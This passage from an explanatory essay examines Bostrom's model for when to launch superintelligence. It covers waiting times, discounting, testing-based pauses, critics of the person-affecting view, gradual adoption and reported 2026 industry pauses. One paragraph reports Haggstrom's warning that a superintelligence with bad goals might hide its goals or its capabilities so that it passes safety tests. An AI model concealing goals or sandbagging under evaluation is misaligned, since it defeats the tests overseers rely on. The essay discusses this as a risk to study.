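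The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance that she lives to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that people should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If the probability is already lower than that, they should launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth every year. One more year of research removes about 5 percentage points of risk, which adds 70 years to the life expectancy of someone who survives the wait. But she has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and losing a 50 percent chance of living 1,400 years, which lowers her life expectancy by 17.5 years. The gain is larger, so she should wait. Once the risk is down to 10 percent, another year removes only one point, which adds 14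 years, while the chance of dying during the wait takes away 31.5. Her life expectancy is highest if she waits 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting that long raises it from 700 years to about 910.

If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, people should launch immediately, even if it started at 50 percent. A year of research would then remove half a percentage point of risk, which would gain 7 years, but the delay would still lose 17.5. If the risk fell by half every year, they should wait 3.9 years, because most of the danger would soon be gone. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

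One of Bostrom's published waiting times does not fit his formula. He gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, but the formula gives about 31 years. This looks like a copying error, since he gives the same 14.3 years for an initial risk of 80 percent, and it does not affect the other figures. A reader who programmed the model reported a small error in these results, probably this one.

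### What changes the answer

Bostrom adds three refinements in turn. He discounts future years by 3 percent annually, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and makes utility concave, so that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects a long life. The last change reflects the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that could double their remaining years or kill them at once. The table gives his waiting times for three combinations of initial risk and yearly progress.

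| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| And concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the gain from a successful launch. At 3 percent, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. A better life after launch increases the gain again. The middle column is fairly stable, but in the last column the recommended wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on the discount rate, which people have no agreed way to choose.

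The model's constant death rate also affects the timing. An annual risk of 1 in 40 gives the right average remaining lifespan but too many early deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in his model. At the lower rate, the best wait in the basic model's 50 percent case is about 20 years, by which time the risk is down to 6 percent. The best wait for people now alive is probably between 9 and 20 years, because their death rate will rise as they age.

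Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left should launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour earlier dates.

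### A fast approach and a short pause

Safety research will probably advance at an uneven rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence but before it is widely released, because researchers could then study the system and use it in their work. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system will exist in five years, and the risk of launching it falls by 10 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five more years, and 2 percent from then on. If the risk of launching today would be 50 percent, it will be about 30 percent when the system arrives. Bostrom finds that people should then pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 15 percent. If today's risk were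 20 percent, the best pause would be 3.6 months.

Both pauses end exactly when a stage of fast progress ends, which is why pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his eight scenarios. Their lengths depend largely on when he assumes research will slow down, and he supports those assumptions with general reasoning, not data.

If people could also speed up the system's arrival, the best plan in the 50 percent case would be to build it immediately, study it for about four years, and launch it 11 months before it would otherwise have existed. This would raise the risk at launch from 15 percent to about 20 percent, but the benefits would come more than two years sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks leaders may have little control over when the technology arrives, and more over how long they pause afterwards.

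He also replaces the fixed pause with a policy that responds to safety tests. In this version, the system's initial risk is unknown, with seven levels between 1 and 99 percent equally likely, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. An immediate test would lower people's average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20 if the system passed and raise it to about 80 if it failed. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 years after the system arrives to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. People do better on average in both scenarios because they can act on what they learn, which is the source of quasi-option value.

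These gains depend on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, warns that a superintelligence with bad goals might hide them, or hide how capable it is. People would then learn little from a passed test, but might launch the system sooner because it passed.

### How a pause can become irreversible

A pause keeps the option to launch, but imposing one may close other options. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A ban might push research into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. Enforcing it might require controls that moved the world towards totalitarianism, the danger that worried Caplan. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

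The last danger could arise even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. Leaders might keep postponing the launch, like someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure is not. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors might then feel the same.

A reader raised a similar worry about the model itself, that if each generation should wait three more years, the launch will never come. In the basic version, this does not happen as long as the risk keeps falling. People should launch once the risk falls to a fixed level, which is the same for a later generation with the same life expectancy, so the wait gets shorter every year.

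Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Government bans can last longer and more easily outlast their purpose. A global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, so it is the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

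### Critics of counting only the living

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. This surprised readers who knew his earlier work on the enormous value of future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say that he only worked out what one moral view implies, while other people use the result to argue for speed. Haggstrom worries most about policymakers taking the result literally.

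He also objects that the model replaces what people want with a measure of their wellbeing. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

Commenters on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, made similar complaints. They objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, which a count of their own healthy years leaves out. One commenter argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked the existence of everyone born since for any faint hope of immortality.

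Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it helps to work out each part separately. He answered the point about children by noting that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. On consent, he said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations.

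This last reply shows that people care less about the future than about themselves, but not that they would accept extinction in exchange for longer lives. Even a modest concern for later generations greatly changes the answer. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the basic 50 percent case, that would allow a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4, and would reduce the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

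In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. But in the second case, the survivors could rebuild and still decide what to do with the future. The model gives no weight to that difference, which is the main issue in the debate over reversibility.

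### If later generations count

Bostrom left the impersonal case, which also counts people who might live later, for future work that he says he may never do. His 2003 argument suggests the answer, since it held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, the chance that civilization survives matters most, and the main reason to hurry is that something other than superintelligence might destroy it first.

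If h is the yearly probability of such a disaster, the best time to launch is when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). The table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth every year, and assumes that a successful launch would remove the other dangers.

| What people want to maximize | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive (basic model) | 19% | 9.4 years |
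| Survival, with other dangers of 10% a century | 1% | 37 years |
| Survival, with other dangers of 1% a century | 0.1% | 59 years |
| Survival, with other dangers of 0.1% a century | 0.01% | 81 years |

These waits assume that progress continues at the same rate for decades. If it slows, the two views diverge more. Suppose a system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that risk falls by only 2 percent of its current value each year. In the basic model, someone who counts only people alive today should launch at once. Someone who wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival should wait about 170 years if other dangers carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per century.

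On the impersonal view, a delay is worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk of launching by more than it increases other risks, such as a war over enforcement or a permanent tyranny. If enforcing a 50-year pause brought a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny, that risk would outweigh a reduction in extinction risk from 4 percent to 1 percent.

Both calculations also treat every successful launch as equally good, although the owners of the first superintelligence might use it to lock in their own power or values. More time before the launch might let people prevent this by sharing control more widely, but neither calculation includes that benefit.

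### Launching a little at a time

The choice is less stark if people can adopt a technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. Firms in different sectors can switch to it at different times, and if a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched may be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

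Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful and hard to abandon slowly at first and faster later. Using it everywhere immediately would bring larger gains, but would leave more of the economy unable to stop using it if it proved harmful. If the damage would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, firms would adopt it too fast, because they do not bear all the damage they might cause.

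Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and releasing it cautiously. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption fits the second part of that advice better, because they study only how fast people should take up a technology that already exists. Their approach also works best for disasters that people survive and can learn from. If the first disaster would be extinction, a long record without one is weak evidence of safety, especially if the system becomes more powerful as more of the economy depends on it. In that case, gradual adoption would help only if smaller failures came first as a warning.

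### Attempts to buy time in 2026

Haggstrom also criticized Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for insisting early in 2026 that companies had to keep making AI more capable. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

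Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The wider politics are less favourable to delay. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

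How much these efforts achieve depends on when the extra time comes. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, two more years of research before the system exists would reduce the risk by about 19 percent, while two years of study after it exists would reduce it by about half. But a company can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. That might cover his first stage of rapid progress, but pausing through the following year of fairly fast progress would require rivals to stop as well.
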